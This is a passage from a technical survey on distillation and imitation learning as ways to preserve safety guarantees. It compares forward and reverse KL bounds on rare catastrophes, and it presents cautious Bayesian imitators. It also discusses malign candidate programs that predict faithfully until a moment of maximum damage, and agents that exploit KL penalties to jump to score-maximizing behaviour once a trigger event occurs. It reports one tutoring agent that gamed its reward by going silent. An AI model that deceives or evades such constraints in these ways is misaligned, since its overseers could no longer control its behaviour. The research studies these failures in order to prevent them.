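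Sriraman and colleagues also ran two experiments. In the first, small transformers added 31 numbers modulo 7 and wrote out the intermediate steps. With a clean teacher, most methods succeeded, and cloning learned fastest. The noisy teacher erred with probability 0.2 at each token and produced only noise after its first error. If the calculation takes about thirty tokens, roughly one of its runs in a thousand is entirely correct. With this teacher, both versions of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing from more than a million interactions.

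The second experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as student. At an ordinary level of randomness, the teacher solved 59.89 per cent of the problems, and all the on-policy methods clearly beat cloning. In the noisy condition, the researchers made the teacher's token choices so random that it solved none of the problems, and only one version of NAIL made any progress.

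Standard on-policy distillation also queries the teacher about the student's own text, but it failed in both experiments. It samples that text from the student's probabilities, so a student that has learned some of the noise soon leaves the correct path, where the noisy teacher is no help. In these experiments NAIL always chose the student's most probable token and stayed on the path for longer.

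### When the corrections do not take

On-policy distillation sometimes fails even with a strong teacher. In *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe runs in which the student's probabilities overlap heavily with the teacher's while its text becomes long and repetitive. They call this spurious agreement. The student matches the teacher, but it has drifted into situations where the teacher's predictions are unreliable. A low disagreement rate on the student's own runs is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it seems.

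Part of the trouble comes from a common shortcut, which is to score only the token the student wrote. Suppose the teacher strongly prefers a token to which the student gives a probability of 0.001. The student writes that token about once in every thousand times it reaches that point, and even then the change in the token's probability is roughly proportional to 0.001. The rest of the time, training makes the student's usual choice less likely without directing the lost probability to the teacher's choice. A student that has never learned to yield to a mentor has this problem because it almost never tries yielding. Zhang and colleagues switch to a loss that averages over the teacher's choices wherever the student gives them too little probability. Averaged over eight attempts per problem, this raised accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points on mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 on programming.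 Cloning the teacher first also helped, because the student then started with some probability on the right tokens.

A network's shared weights cause a separate problem. When Zhang and colleagues trained on a single position, the probability of the student's token almost always moved in the direction set by its reward. In ordinary training, which updates on many positions at once, it did so only about half the time. DAgger's analysis avoids this problem by assuming that each round ends with the best policy for all the data.

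The quality of the teacher's answers also varies. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that a teacher's guidance becomes less useful as the student's text gets longer, and that unreliable feedback can reinforce meaningless continuations. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by randomly sorting the student's tokens into trusted and untrusted. A token is more likely to be trusted the closer the teacher's probability for it comes to the student's. The method uses the ordinary loss for trusted tokens and a gentler one for the rest, and lets the student continue some responses that the teacher began. Average accuracy on three mathematics tests rose from 46.8 to 49.9 per cent. If the teacher has a safety guarantee, this sorting could weaken the corrections that matter most. The tokens most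 likely to be untrusted are those to which the student gives a much higher probability than the teacher does, and some of them may be the dangerous errors that the designers wanted to correct.

### Correcting agents during a task

When an agent uses tools or searches the web, its actions are harder to undo than a sentence is to discard during training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) revive the takeover idea for such agents in *UOPD*. In a preliminary experiment on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks described in text, they replaced a single student action with a teacher action and changed nothing else. The success rate rose from about 14 to 26 per cent when they replaced an action that the teacher had given a low probability, but only to 16 per cent when they replaced the action at a random turn.

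Their training method turns this into a rule. The teacher takes over the turns it is least confident about, at first about 30 per cent of them and later 5 per cent, and the student learns to imitate its replacements. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, a three-billion-parameter student reached 88.8 per cent success, against 85.3 for ordinary on-policy distillation. Success fell to 84.3 per cent when the student imitated the replacements but the agent did not carry them out, and to 80.8 when the agent carried them out but the student did not imitate them. On a simulated shopping site, more help lowered the student's success from 69.3 per cent to 59.4 when the teacher took over 50 per cent of turns at first and 30 per cent by the end.

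Zhang, Xu and colleagues also prove that takeovers improve the assisted runs if the teacher's replacements are better on average than the student's proposals. Unlike DAgger's m, their comparison realistically assumes that the student continues after each replacement. A teacher might choose a fast, narrow route that it can follow safely but the student cannot. The condition allows some takeovers like this if the others make up for them, so it does not limit the risk in any single run.

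### Can a theoretical teacher answer?

The teachers in these language-model experiments could always produce an answer, although no theorem covered their behavior. A teacher that does have a theorem may be unable to answer. An incomputable agent cannot label anything, and a predictive controller has no answer in a state from which no sequence of inputs satisfies the constraints. The controller's theorem typically shows that if a solution exists at the start, one will exist in every later state the controller reaches. But the student's own actions may already have led to a state where none exists.

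In principle, a Bayesian teacher can usually choose an action after the student's mistakes, because it can update its beliefs on any history to which its prior gives a positive probability, including one full of actions it would not have chosen. But designers can't cite Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem in support of that action, because the theorem covers runs in which their agent and its mentors act. Their agent becomes cautious after a long series of good rewards, which a history of the student's mistakes may not contain. A catastrophe may even have happened already without any mentor causing it, which the theorem rules out for the agent's own runs.

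The parameter m depends on the teacher's competence in such situations, because it measures how much harm a mistake does when the teacher acts afterwards. If the teacher cannot recover from one wrong step, m is large and DAgger's bound is weak. Designers therefore need a guarantee that holds from every situation the student is likely to reach, or at least a test for whether a situation meets the theorem's assumptions. With such a test, they could stop a training run when it reaches a situation that doesn't, and keep only the labels that the theorem supports. The student would then have no training for situations outside the assumptions, so it would need some other safe response there, such as shutting down or calling a human operator.

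## Which properties survive training on forward or reverse KL divergence?

A student rarely matches its teacher exactly, and the training loss determines which disagreements are penalized most. Behaviour cloning with logarithmic loss minimizes the forward KL divergence, while on-policy distillation usually minimizes the reverse. *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) shows that the two losses change the student in almost the same way once it is close to a teacher it can represent. The choice of loss therefore matters mainly when the student cannot represent the teacher or starts far from it.

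### What each direction punishes

The forward KL divergence, KL(P, Q), weights each run by its probability under the teacher, P. The reverse swaps the teacher's distribution and the student's, Q:

KL(Q, P) = Σ Q(τ) log (Q(τ) / P(τ))

A run that the teacher never produces adds nothing to the forward KL sum, however often the student produces it. Such runs raise the forward KL only indirectly, by leaving the student less probability for the teacher's runs. The forward KL becomes infinite only if the student gives zero probability to a run that the teacher sometimes produces. The reverse KL becomes infinite if the student ever produces a run that the teacher never does, while runs that the student omits raise it only indirectly.

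Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, illustrate the difference with a teacher that avoids a tree by steering left or right with equal probability. The student draws its steering from a bell curve of fixed width, which has only one peak. Let −1 mean left and +1 right, and let both the teacher's two peaks and the student's curve have a standard deviation of 0.2. The divergences, in nats (natural-log units), are then:

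| Centre of the student's curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0, straight at the tree | 11.8 | 9.1 |
| +1, to the right of the tree | 24.3 | 0.7 |

When a teacher steers left and right around a tree equally often, a student that models its actions as a Gaussian of fixed width learns different behaviour under each divergence. Forward KL centres the Gaussian on the average of the teacher's actions, so the student drives into the tree. Reverse KL makes the student pick one side. In simulated tasks, Ke and colleagues found that students trained with reverse KL settled on one of the teacher's options, while forward KL produced unsafe averages.

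*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) repeats a common argument, based on examples like this, that reverse KL gives safer but less varied imitation. But the example depends on the bell curve. A network that chooses from a list containing "left", "straight" and "right" can give them probabilities of 0.5, 0 and 0.5, which makes both divergences zero. Language models choose from a list of tokens, so their errors need not look like averages.

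### Limits on a rare event

Let A be an event with probability p under the teacher and q under the student. Grouping all runs into two outcomes, A and not A, cannot increase a KL divergence. Therefore

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P, Q)

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ KL(Q, P)

If the teacher's catastrophe rate is again 10⁻⁹ per run and the divergence is 0.1 nats, the first term in the forward inequality is negligible and the second is almost exactly −log(1 − q). The student's catastrophe rate, q, can therefore be as high as 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. The limit would be the same for a teacher that never caused a catastrophe.

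In the reverse inequality, the factor log(q/p) grows as the event becomes rarer for the teacher. The left side reaches 0.1 when q is about 0.7 per cent, so the student's rate can be no higher than that. This limit is about a fourteenth of the forward limit but still nearly seven million times the teacher's rate. The dependence on p is only logarithmic, so if the teacher's rate were 10⁻¹⁸, the limit would still be about 0.3 per cent.

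To guarantee that the student's rate is at most twice the teacher's, designers need a forward KL of at most about 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ or a reverse KL of at most about 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, so the direction makes little difference for a guarantee this strict.

If the teacher's violation rate is exactly zero, as with a hard constraint, any finite reverse KL proves that the student never violates the constraint either. But a network's usual softmax output layer gives every action some positive probability, so the reverse KL from such a teacher is infinite throughout training. Engineers can replace the teacher's zeros with tiny probabilities, which brings back the logarithmic limit. They can also block the forbidden actions in the network's output, but the constraint check then runs outside the network.

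### Behaviour that the teacher shows only sometimes

Suppose the teacher asks for help in 1 per cent of runs, at random. A student that never asks but otherwise behaves identically has a reverse KL of log(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, and an infinite forward KL.

An infinite penalty for never asking does not ensure that the student asks often. If the forward KL is D, the two-outcome inequality gives

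q ≥ p × exp(−1 − D/p).

With p = 0.01 and D = 0.1, this bound allows the student to ask as rarely as once in six million runs. At D = 0.01, solving the inequality exactly shows that the student must ask in at least one run in about 630. Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training diffusion models, uses for this purpose, allows a loss of 22 percentage points at D = 0.1, so it cannot rule out losing a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs. The exact inequality keeps the student's rate above 0.8 per cent only if D is about 0.0002 or less.

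Under reverse KL, the student can stop asking for help with little penalty because the teacher asks at random. If the teacher always asks in some situation, a student that acts alone there incurs a severe penalty, because the teacher never does so. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands over to its mentor at random to explore, and by a fixed rule for safety. Training on reverse KL could remove the exploratory hand-overs with little penalty, and the student might lose the regret bound with them. Forward and reverse KL both penalise a student that ignores the safety rule, but if the penalty is finite, it adds less to the loss when the situations that call for a hand-over are rarer.

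Reverse KL better protects guarantees that the agent will not do something, especially when the teacher's probability of doing it is zero. Forward KL better protects guarantees that rely on the agent continuing to explore, ask or vary its behaviour. Guarantees about expected payoff survive equally well under either, because Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation in terms of either divergence. Preserving the guarantees of an agent like Ebtekar and Cohen's requires both divergences to be small.

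### Whose situations enter the average

A training loss can use forward or reverse KL on histories from either the student or the teacher. For example, *Rethinking Reverse KL as Adaptive Entropy Distillation* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a loss that measures forward KL at each token of the student's own text. Papers often treat reverse KL and on-policy sampling as a single choice, and for whole runs they do go together, because the reverse KL is the sum of stepwise divergences averaged over histories that the student reaches, while the forward KL averages over the teacher's.

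The limits on rare events hold only for the divergences between whole runs. Suppose a robot teacher enters a certain room in 0.1 per cent of runs and, once inside, causes an accident with probability one in a million, so its accident rate is 10⁻⁹. The student enters in 1 per cent of runs and always causes the accident. The reverse KL, averaged over the student's runs, is 0.152 nats. This gives a reverse limit of about 1 per cent, which is consistent with the student's true rate. The same stepwise divergences averaged over the teacher's runs come to only 0.028 nats, because the teacher rarely enters the room. Using that figure in the formula would give an incorrect limit of 0.2 per cent, a fifth of the student's true rate.

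Training on the student's own runs can also favor a worse policy. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, construct a problem with a good and a bad candidate policy. The bad policy often visits a state where the good policy would differ greatly from the teacher, although the good policy would rarely reach that state. If training starts with the bad policy, the good one scores worse on the resulting runs, so training with the usual losses never switches to it. Their algorithm corrects this by giving less weight to histories that a candidate would seldom reach and by capping the total disagreement with the teacher that it counts in any run.

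With a similar cap, the teacher's runs are enough. In this second method, the learner adds up a candidate's stepwise reverse KL along each recorded run, counts at most 1 per run, and selects the candidate with the lowest average. Let L be the smallest whole-run reverse KL that any candidate achieves. After n runs, with probability at least 1 − δ, the selected student satisfies

KL(Q, P) ≤ C × B × (L + log(|Π|/δ)/n)

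where C is a constant and B limits how much of a candidate's divergence can come from a few very bad runs. The algorithm that uses the student's runs has the same guarantee, so learners do not have to choose their data source to match the direction of the divergence. Both methods require the teacher to reveal its probabilities for all actions. If it reveals only the probability of the action taken, learning from the student's runs can need far more data, because those actions may show little about what the teacher prefers.

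For safety, the problem is B, which is at least as large as the reverse KL of the worst candidate. If one candidate always causes an event that has probability 10⁻⁹ under the teacher, B is at least 20.7. Ignoring constants, a best candidate with L = 0.001 then gives a limit of about 0.02 nats however much data there is, and the event could still happen in 0.15 per cent of runs. If the teacher never causes the event, B is infinite and the theorem no longer applies.

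### A comparison on harmful requests

*Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared forward and reverse KL divergence in a safety experiment. Language models often refuse harmful requests in English but comply in languages with less training data. The experiment used one model as both teacher and student. The student saw a request in a language such as Bengali, while the teacher also saw the English version and an instruction to reason in English. The student wrote the responses in every condition, so only the divergence changed.

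The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that did not get a safe answer. On the MultiJail test set, Qwen-3-8B had a rate of 21.68 per cent before training, 12.79 after training with forward KL and 10.04 after training with reverse KL. Reverse KL also gave a lower rate than forward KL on a second test set, PKU-SafeRLHF (7.62 against 9.53). With LLaMA-3-8B, reverse KL gave lower rates on MultiJail (2.03 against 2.67) and PKU-SafeRLHF (1.78 against 3.84).

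The direction of these results fits the theory, since the teacher avoids harmful answers. However, the attack success rate also counts invalid answers, such as unintelligible text. For Qwen-3-8B trained with reverse KL, invalid answers in Swahili alone contribute about 6 of the 10.04 points. Some of the advantage over forward KL on this model may therefore reflect clearer writing instead of more refusals. This matters less for LLaMA-3-8B, which produced few invalid answers. Changing the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 lowered the PKU-SafeRLHF figure for Qwen-3-8B with reverse KL from 7.62 to 4.21, a larger change than the difference between the forward and reverse KL results. The experiment is reasonable evidence about failures that occur in several per cent of cases, but it cannot show what happens to much rarer ones.

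### How far the student spreads its choices

The entropy of a student's choices, −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how widely it spreads probability over actions. Zucchet and Linderman prove that once training on forward KL has converged, the average entropy of a network with a softmax output equals the teacher's plus the remaining divergence. If 0.1 nats of divergence remain, the student's average entropy is 0.1 nats higher than the teacher's. Ordinary training on text is a special case, and the predicted relation held closely for OLMo 2, a family of open language models. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that such models tend to leak probability onto text that the data do not contain, an error that the forward limit on rare events allows.

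Reverse KL usually has the opposite effect, called mode-seeking. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues (2026) found that the teacher was highly uncertain at 18.5 per cent of tokens when solving competition mathematics problems, compared with 6.8 per cent for a student distilled with reverse KL.

On-policy sampling does not appear to cause this narrowing. Zucchet and Linderman distilled larger Qwen3 models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, testing forward and reverse KL on text written by the teacher and on text written by the student. Reverse KL lowered entropy and forward KL raised it in both cases. Training on the student's text instead of the teacher's raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as large an effect. They ran each setting once.

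Nor does reverse KL always favour concentration. At a fixed history it equals

−Σ q(a) log p(a) − entropy(q)

where p and q are now the action probabilities of teacher and student. The first term draws the student towards the teacher's favourite actions, and the second rewards it for spreading out. As Li and colleagues point out, the objective already contains both forces. A student free to choose any probabilities would copy the teacher exactly, so the narrowing must come from the limits of the network or its training. In Zucchet and Linderman's small simulated model, reverse KL even raised entropy above the teacher's when the student had too many situations to learn or the teacher was very uncertain. They did not see this on average in real language models but expect it in some situations. Designers therefore can't rely on reverse KL to keep a student within the teacher's habits in the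 situations that are hardest to learn.

### Mixed and shortened losses

The generalized Jensen–Shannon divergence interpolates between the two directions. Kim and Baek (2026), in *Explain in Your Own Words*, define it as

β × KL(P, M) + (1 − β) × KL(Q, M), with M = βP + (1 − β)Q.

The generalized Jensen-Shannon divergence trains like forward KL when β is near 0 and like reverse KL when β is near 1. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, β = ½ scored between the two on every test. The divergence is never infinite for β between 0 and 1, which makes training easier but removes the strongest protections of both forward and reverse KL. At β = ½, a student that stops asking for help adds about 0.0035 nats to the divergence, and a divergence of 0.1 nats allows the catastrophe in up to 26 per cent of runs. These values are not directly comparable with KL values because the divergence cannot exceed 0.69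 nats.

A weighted sum of forward and reverse KL is infinite whenever either one is. If the plain average of the two whole-run divergences is 0.1, neither can exceed 0.2, and the student's probability of catastrophe is at most about 1.3 per cent. Several methods for language models combine the two selectively. Jin and colleagues add forward KL only where the teacher is uncertain. Compared with other on-policy methods, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved at least once in eight attempts by 1.4 to 5.1 percentage points. In the takeover method UOPD, Zhang and colleagues apply reverse KL to the actions that the student keeps and forward KL to the teacher's replacements.

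Li and colleagues instead reweight reverse KL so that the term favouring the teacher's preferred actions counts more when the teacher is confident. The loss is then lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's raised to a power α and rescaled to sum to 1. This change improved average scores on instruction-following tests, but it could remove a rare safe action. For example, if a teacher with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens asks for help with probability 0.01 and acts with probability 0.99, their formula makes α about 192, and the student's target probability of asking is below 10⁻³⁸⁰.

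Many implementations save computation by comparing only the most probable tokens instead of the whole vocabulary, which can have a similar effect. *E²-OPSD* (2026) uses the teacher's top tokens and combines the rest into a single "tail" category. If the tail has a total probability of 1 per cent under both models, the student can put all of it on one dangerous token without changing the loss. Jin and colleagues' forward term uses only the teacher's top 16 tokens and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. At its minimum, the student gives every other token a probability of zero, so this term discourages a request for help if its token ranks seventeenth. Designers who need the student to keep a rare safe action, or to avoid a particular dangerous one, should include that action's token in the comparison whatever its rank.

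## Can an imitator come with a safety theorem of its own?

With the methods described so far, engineers train an ordinary network and then try to bound how much its behavior differs from the teacher's. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) instead designed an imitator so that they could prove a safety theorem about it. The imitator queries the teacher when it is uncertain, and they proved that events that are sufficiently unlikely when the teacher acts stay unlikely when the imitator acts. The proof covers a single run that never restarts, so it doesn't rely on practice runs in which mistakes have no consequences.

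### How the cautious imitator chooses an action

The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of candidate policies, any of which might be the teacher's, and gives each a prior weight. The list could contain every program that runs in linear time, for example, with more weight on shorter programs. The imitator then repeats these steps:

1. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using only the actions that the teacher chose.
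2. It ranks the candidates by weight and keeps a top set. A candidate belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all candidates ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more candidates.
3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action, and takes the action with that probability.
4. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability, θ, it lets the teacher choose.

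Suppose the top set has two candidates. One gives "brake" a probability of 0.7 and "steer" 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.2. If any candidate in the top set gives an action a probability of zero, the imitator won't take that action.

Let π(a) be the teacher's true probability of taking action a. If the teacher's policy is in the top set, the lowest probability for a cannot exceed π(a). When the imitator asks, the teacher also picks a with probability π(a). The total probability of a is therefore at most

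(1 + θ) × π(a).

The safety theorem depends on this inequality, which limits the ratio between the two probabilities for each action separately. If the teacher never takes an action, the imitator therefore doesn't take it either. Total variation and KL divergence, by contrast, measure a total or an average.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the teacher's true policy and |A| the number of possible actions, and define

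s = |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Cohen and colleagues first prove that the true policy stays in the top set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − α/w. The reciprocal of the true policy's weight starts at 1/w and never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w. The remaining results, except the limit on queries, assume the true policy stays in the top set.

The theorem on queries bounds the expected sum of θ³ over an endless run by s, so queries become rarer but need not stop. For example, θ could fall as 1/√t, where t is the step number, and the imitator would then query the teacher about 2000 times in the first million steps. A third theorem shows that the imitator's action probabilities converge to the teacher's. A fourth shows that the reverse KL divergence between their runs grows no faster than t^(2/3), so the average divergence per step approaches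 zero.

The fifth theorem is the one about safety. Let B be any event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability when the teacher acts throughout. Let q be the probability that B happens in the imitator's run while the true policy is in the top set. The proof shows that

q ≤ p × exp((t² × s / q)^(1/3)),

and the theorem turns this into an explicit limit on q. As p approaches zero, the limit does too, but only about as fast as t² × s / (log(1/p))³. It falls so slowly because a rare event might coincide with unusually long periods of querying, in which the factors 1 + θ multiply up. To cover runs in which the true policy leaves the top set, designers must add α/w to the limit. The theorem doesn't need a limit on how much harm B does, unlike bounds on expected payoff.

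### The theorem applied to a small example

Cohen and colleagues illustrate the imitator with a teacher who works at a travel agency. When one of her three clients needs a restaurant recommendation, she makes four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. For each client and each choice, she says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. This gives 3¹², or about half a million, candidate policies. A client leaves when some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own preferences do.

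With α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked the employee for help an average of about 487 times in 2¹⁵ (32,768) steps over 20 simulations, and no client left. Clients need a recommendation in three-eighths of the steps, so the imitator handled about 96 per cent of the requests alone. In one simulation, the best-supported candidate after 1000 steps gave a particular combination of choices a probability of 2/9. Others in the top set gave it probabilities from 1/9 to 4/9, so the imitator used the lowest of these probabilities, 1/9.

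The safety theorem guarantees far less than the simulations suggest. If all candidates start with equal weight, s is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem then guarantees that q is below 1 per cent only for events whose probability under the teacher is below about exp(−3 × 10²⁰). For events with a probability above exp(−6 × 10¹⁹), its upper limit on q exceeds 1. Every possible event in the example falls in this second group, because even the least likely sequence of 32,768 steps has a probability of at least exp(−235,000).

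In this example, the theorem therefore gives a useful bound only for events that the teacher never causes. The probability that the imitator ever omits the Michelin star for a client who always wants one is at most about 5 × 10⁻⁹. But a client can also leave after an unlucky series of individually acceptable recommendations, and the theorem gives no useful bound on the probability of that. The theorem shows that safe imitation without restarts is possible in principle, but the simulations are the only evidence that this particular imitator keeps its clients.

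Much of the gap comes from the limit on queries, which would allow 6 × 10¹⁹ queries in 32,768 steps. Using the observed number instead would narrow the gap, but not enough. If the values of θ add up to 487 over a run, the factors 1 + θ multiply to at least 2⁴⁸⁷, or about 10¹⁴⁷. In an online discussion of the result, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), a critic asked whether the imitator's risk could stay within 1 + ε times the teacher's for a small ε. Schemes that call an imitator many times would need such a bound to stop small excesses from accumulating. Cohen thought it was possible and gave a 75 per cent probability that the weak point was the proof rather than the algorithm.

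### Choosing α and the list of candidates

To keep the true policy in the top set with a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁹, designers must set α a billion times smaller than w. But s grows as 1/α³, so a small α weakens the other guarantees. In the travel example, raising α to 10⁻⁸ would lower the exponent from 3 × 10²⁰ to about 3 × 10¹⁴, but the true policy would then have up to a 0.5 per cent chance of leaving the top set.

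Designers also have to estimate w, and Cohen and colleagues offer no general way to do so. They suggest letting the teacher act alone at first, which normally raises the weight of the true policy before the imitator takes over. This doesn't help much if many candidate policies behave alike during those steps.

A larger problem is that the theorems assume realizability, meaning that the imitator's list of candidate policies includes the teacher's exact policy. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is often unrealistic. The assumption also conflicts with the purpose of distillation, which is to replace a slow planner with a fast network. If every candidate has to run quickly, the list probably omits the planner's exact policy. Engineers could add the planner's own program to the list, but evaluating that candidate would take as long as running the planner. Cohen and colleagues think it plausible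 that the imitator avoids bad events if the best approximation on the list seldom causes them, but they have not proved it.

The safety theorem also assumes that the environment and the teacher respond to an action in the same way no matter who chose it. This fails if, for example, a client treats a message differently on learning that a machine wrote it. The theory also does not account for the time it takes to ask the teacher, and a car in a skid may crash before the teacher answers.

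### Candidates that predict well until it matters

A candidate gains weight by predicting the teacher accurately, and some candidates may do so in order to pursue harmful goals of their own. *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) argues that a rich list contains some programs like this, even if they make up a small fraction of it. One example in the discussion is a program that simulates an alien civilization whose members work out that someone is using the simulation to make predictions. They predict the teacher correctly for as long as this gains them influence, then make a false prediction when it will do the most damage.

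An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the candidates' predictions, so a malign program with enough weight could steer it. The cautious imitator is harder to exploit because it gives each action the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set assigns. As long as the true policy is in that set, a harmful action that the teacher would never take gets a probability of zero. If a malign program falsely predicts that action, the imitator only becomes more likely to ask the teacher, whose answer then counts against the program.

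Cohen therefore presented the method as a solution to inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a learned model's goals match the ones its training was meant to instil. The main dispute was over how many queries the imitator would need. The critic described a case with N candidates, only one of them correct, in which a different wrong candidate disagrees at each of N decisions. The imitator has to query the teacher every time, so the number of queries can be as large as 1/w. Cohen agreed that this was the worst case but thought it unrealistic, because early answers would usually rule out many candidates at once.

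Kosoy sketched a way to need fewer queries when there are two actions, 0 and 1, and all candidates are deterministic. Designers assume that malign candidates have a total weight of at most ε and that the true policy has a weight of at least δ, and they discard every candidate below δ. Let p₀ and p₁ be the total prior weights of the candidates that predict 0 and 1 and that no answer has yet refuted. The predictor follows this rule:

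- If p₀ > p₁ + ε, or p₁ = 0, choose 0.
- If p₁ > p₀ + ε, or p₀ = 0, choose 1.
- Otherwise, ask the teacher.

A lead of more than ε is too large for malign candidates to have produced alone. When the predictor asks, the two sides have similar weights, so the answer removes about half of the total until the remainder is comparable to ε. At most about ε/δ candidates are then left, and each further query removes at least one. The number of queries is therefore of the order of

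log(1/ε) + ε/δ.

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁶, this is about ten queries followed by up to a thousand, compared with up to a million if the predictor waited for all candidates to agree. The sketch assumes that a majority of harmless candidates gives safe advice. A commenter points out that a sequence of actions can still be dangerous when each action comes from a different harmless candidate.

The critic accepted the sketch for deterministic teachers but expected the ratio ε/δ to be squared for stochastic ones. The critic also saw a significant chance that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the number of queries absurdly large. Cohen thought the ratio would be manageable because a program that only predicts should be simpler than a malign one, which must also decide when to deviate from the correct prediction. The critic replied that part of a program can take more bits to describe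 than the whole. For example, a short program might search for a good model of the teacher and then run it, while describing that model directly would take far more bits. Neither argument establishes the size of the ratio, on which Kosoy's query count depends.

Kosoy appealed to infra-Bayesianism for cases where the list lacks the true policy. Its hypotheses can leave unspecified whatever the imitator lacks the resources to model. This addresses the right difficulty, but the critic doubted it would work, and the existing proof of concept cannot yet be used to test it on an agent that acts over time.

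### Keeping an optimizer close to an imitator

An imitator can also limit another agent. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning with a penalty on KL(agent, base), where the base is a network trained to imitate human text. The penalty is meant to keep the agent near behaviour that people trust. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the penalty can fail to do this when the base is an ordinary Bayesian imitator.

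Part of the problem is that KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose the trusted policy never presses a certain button, while the imitator and the agent both press it with probability 0.001 and otherwise act like the trusted policy. The divergence from the agent to the imitator is zero, and the forward divergence from the trusted policy to the imitator is only about 0.001 nats, but the reverse divergence from the agent to the trusted policy is infinite. Imitation training makes the forward divergence small, which does not bound the agent's divergence from the trusted policy.

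Their main theorem concerns an agent that maximizes a score U and waits for an event E that has never happened before. Every candidate in the imitator's list has a twin that behaves identically until E and then acts to earn a nearly maximal score. The twin's program is longer by Δ bits, where Δ depends on how simply a program can compute U, recognise E and specify one further number used in the proof. Shorter programs get more prior weight, so the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. It keeps this share until E because the two make identical predictions up to then. Once E happens, at least this fraction of the imitator's probability is on the score-maximizing policy, so the agent can adopt that policy while using at most Δ bits of KL divergence in total. If Δ were 100, a KL limit of 70 nats for the whole run would allow this, even if the humans who supplied the data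 would never behave that way.

More data barely improves this, because every twin fits the data as well as its original. It only means that some simple events have already occurred, so the agent has to wait for a slightly more complicated one. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

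They looked for a similar effect in Mixtral, an open language model. An agent wrote a tutor's side of a conversation, Mixtral wrote the pupil's, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the pupil's replies sounded. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral's predictions was limited to either 10 or 20 nats over an episode of 256 tokens. With the 20-nat limit it learned to say nothing, and with the 10-nat limit it did so only some of the time. When the agent was silent, the pupil's empty replies counted as neutral and each earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the switch to silence, and staying silent afterwards added little.

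When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's own tutoring to the agent's in 88.7 per cent of comparisons with the 20-nat agents and 84.7 per cent with the 10-nat agents. In longer episodes with the same total allowance, the agents sent empty messages about as often at 10 nats and more often at 20. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can move an imitator into simple behaviour that people seldom show, even with a small allowance. It doesn't test whether score-maximizing behaviour is usually simple, which the theory also requires.

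Cohen, Bengio and colleagues propose replacing the base with the cautious imitator. If the trusted policy is in the top set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the trusted policy does. Lowering the base's probabilities can only raise the divergence, so

KL(agent, cautious imitator) ≥ KL(agent, trusted policy).

Any agent that stays within its allowance relative to the imitator therefore also stays within it relative to the trusted policy. The cautious imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, so the agent must sometimes ask for help instead of acting.

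The protection depends on the size of the allowance. If a catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the trusted policy, a reverse KL divergence allowance of 10 nats lets that probability rise to about 52 per cent. Designers need a much smaller allowance unless they care only about preventing things the trusted policy never does, which any finite allowance rules out. A limit on total variation would be a poor substitute. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues prove that an optimizer under such a limit raises the probability only of actions that maximize its score, which is the behaviour the designers wanted to prevent.

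Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't need an imitator to constrain it, because its prior already makes it wary of untried schemes. It can also learn to outperform an ordinary mentor, which a pure imitator does not try to do. But unlike their safety theorem, the cautious imitator's inequality applies to events of any complexity and throughout the run.

### What a neural approximation would lose

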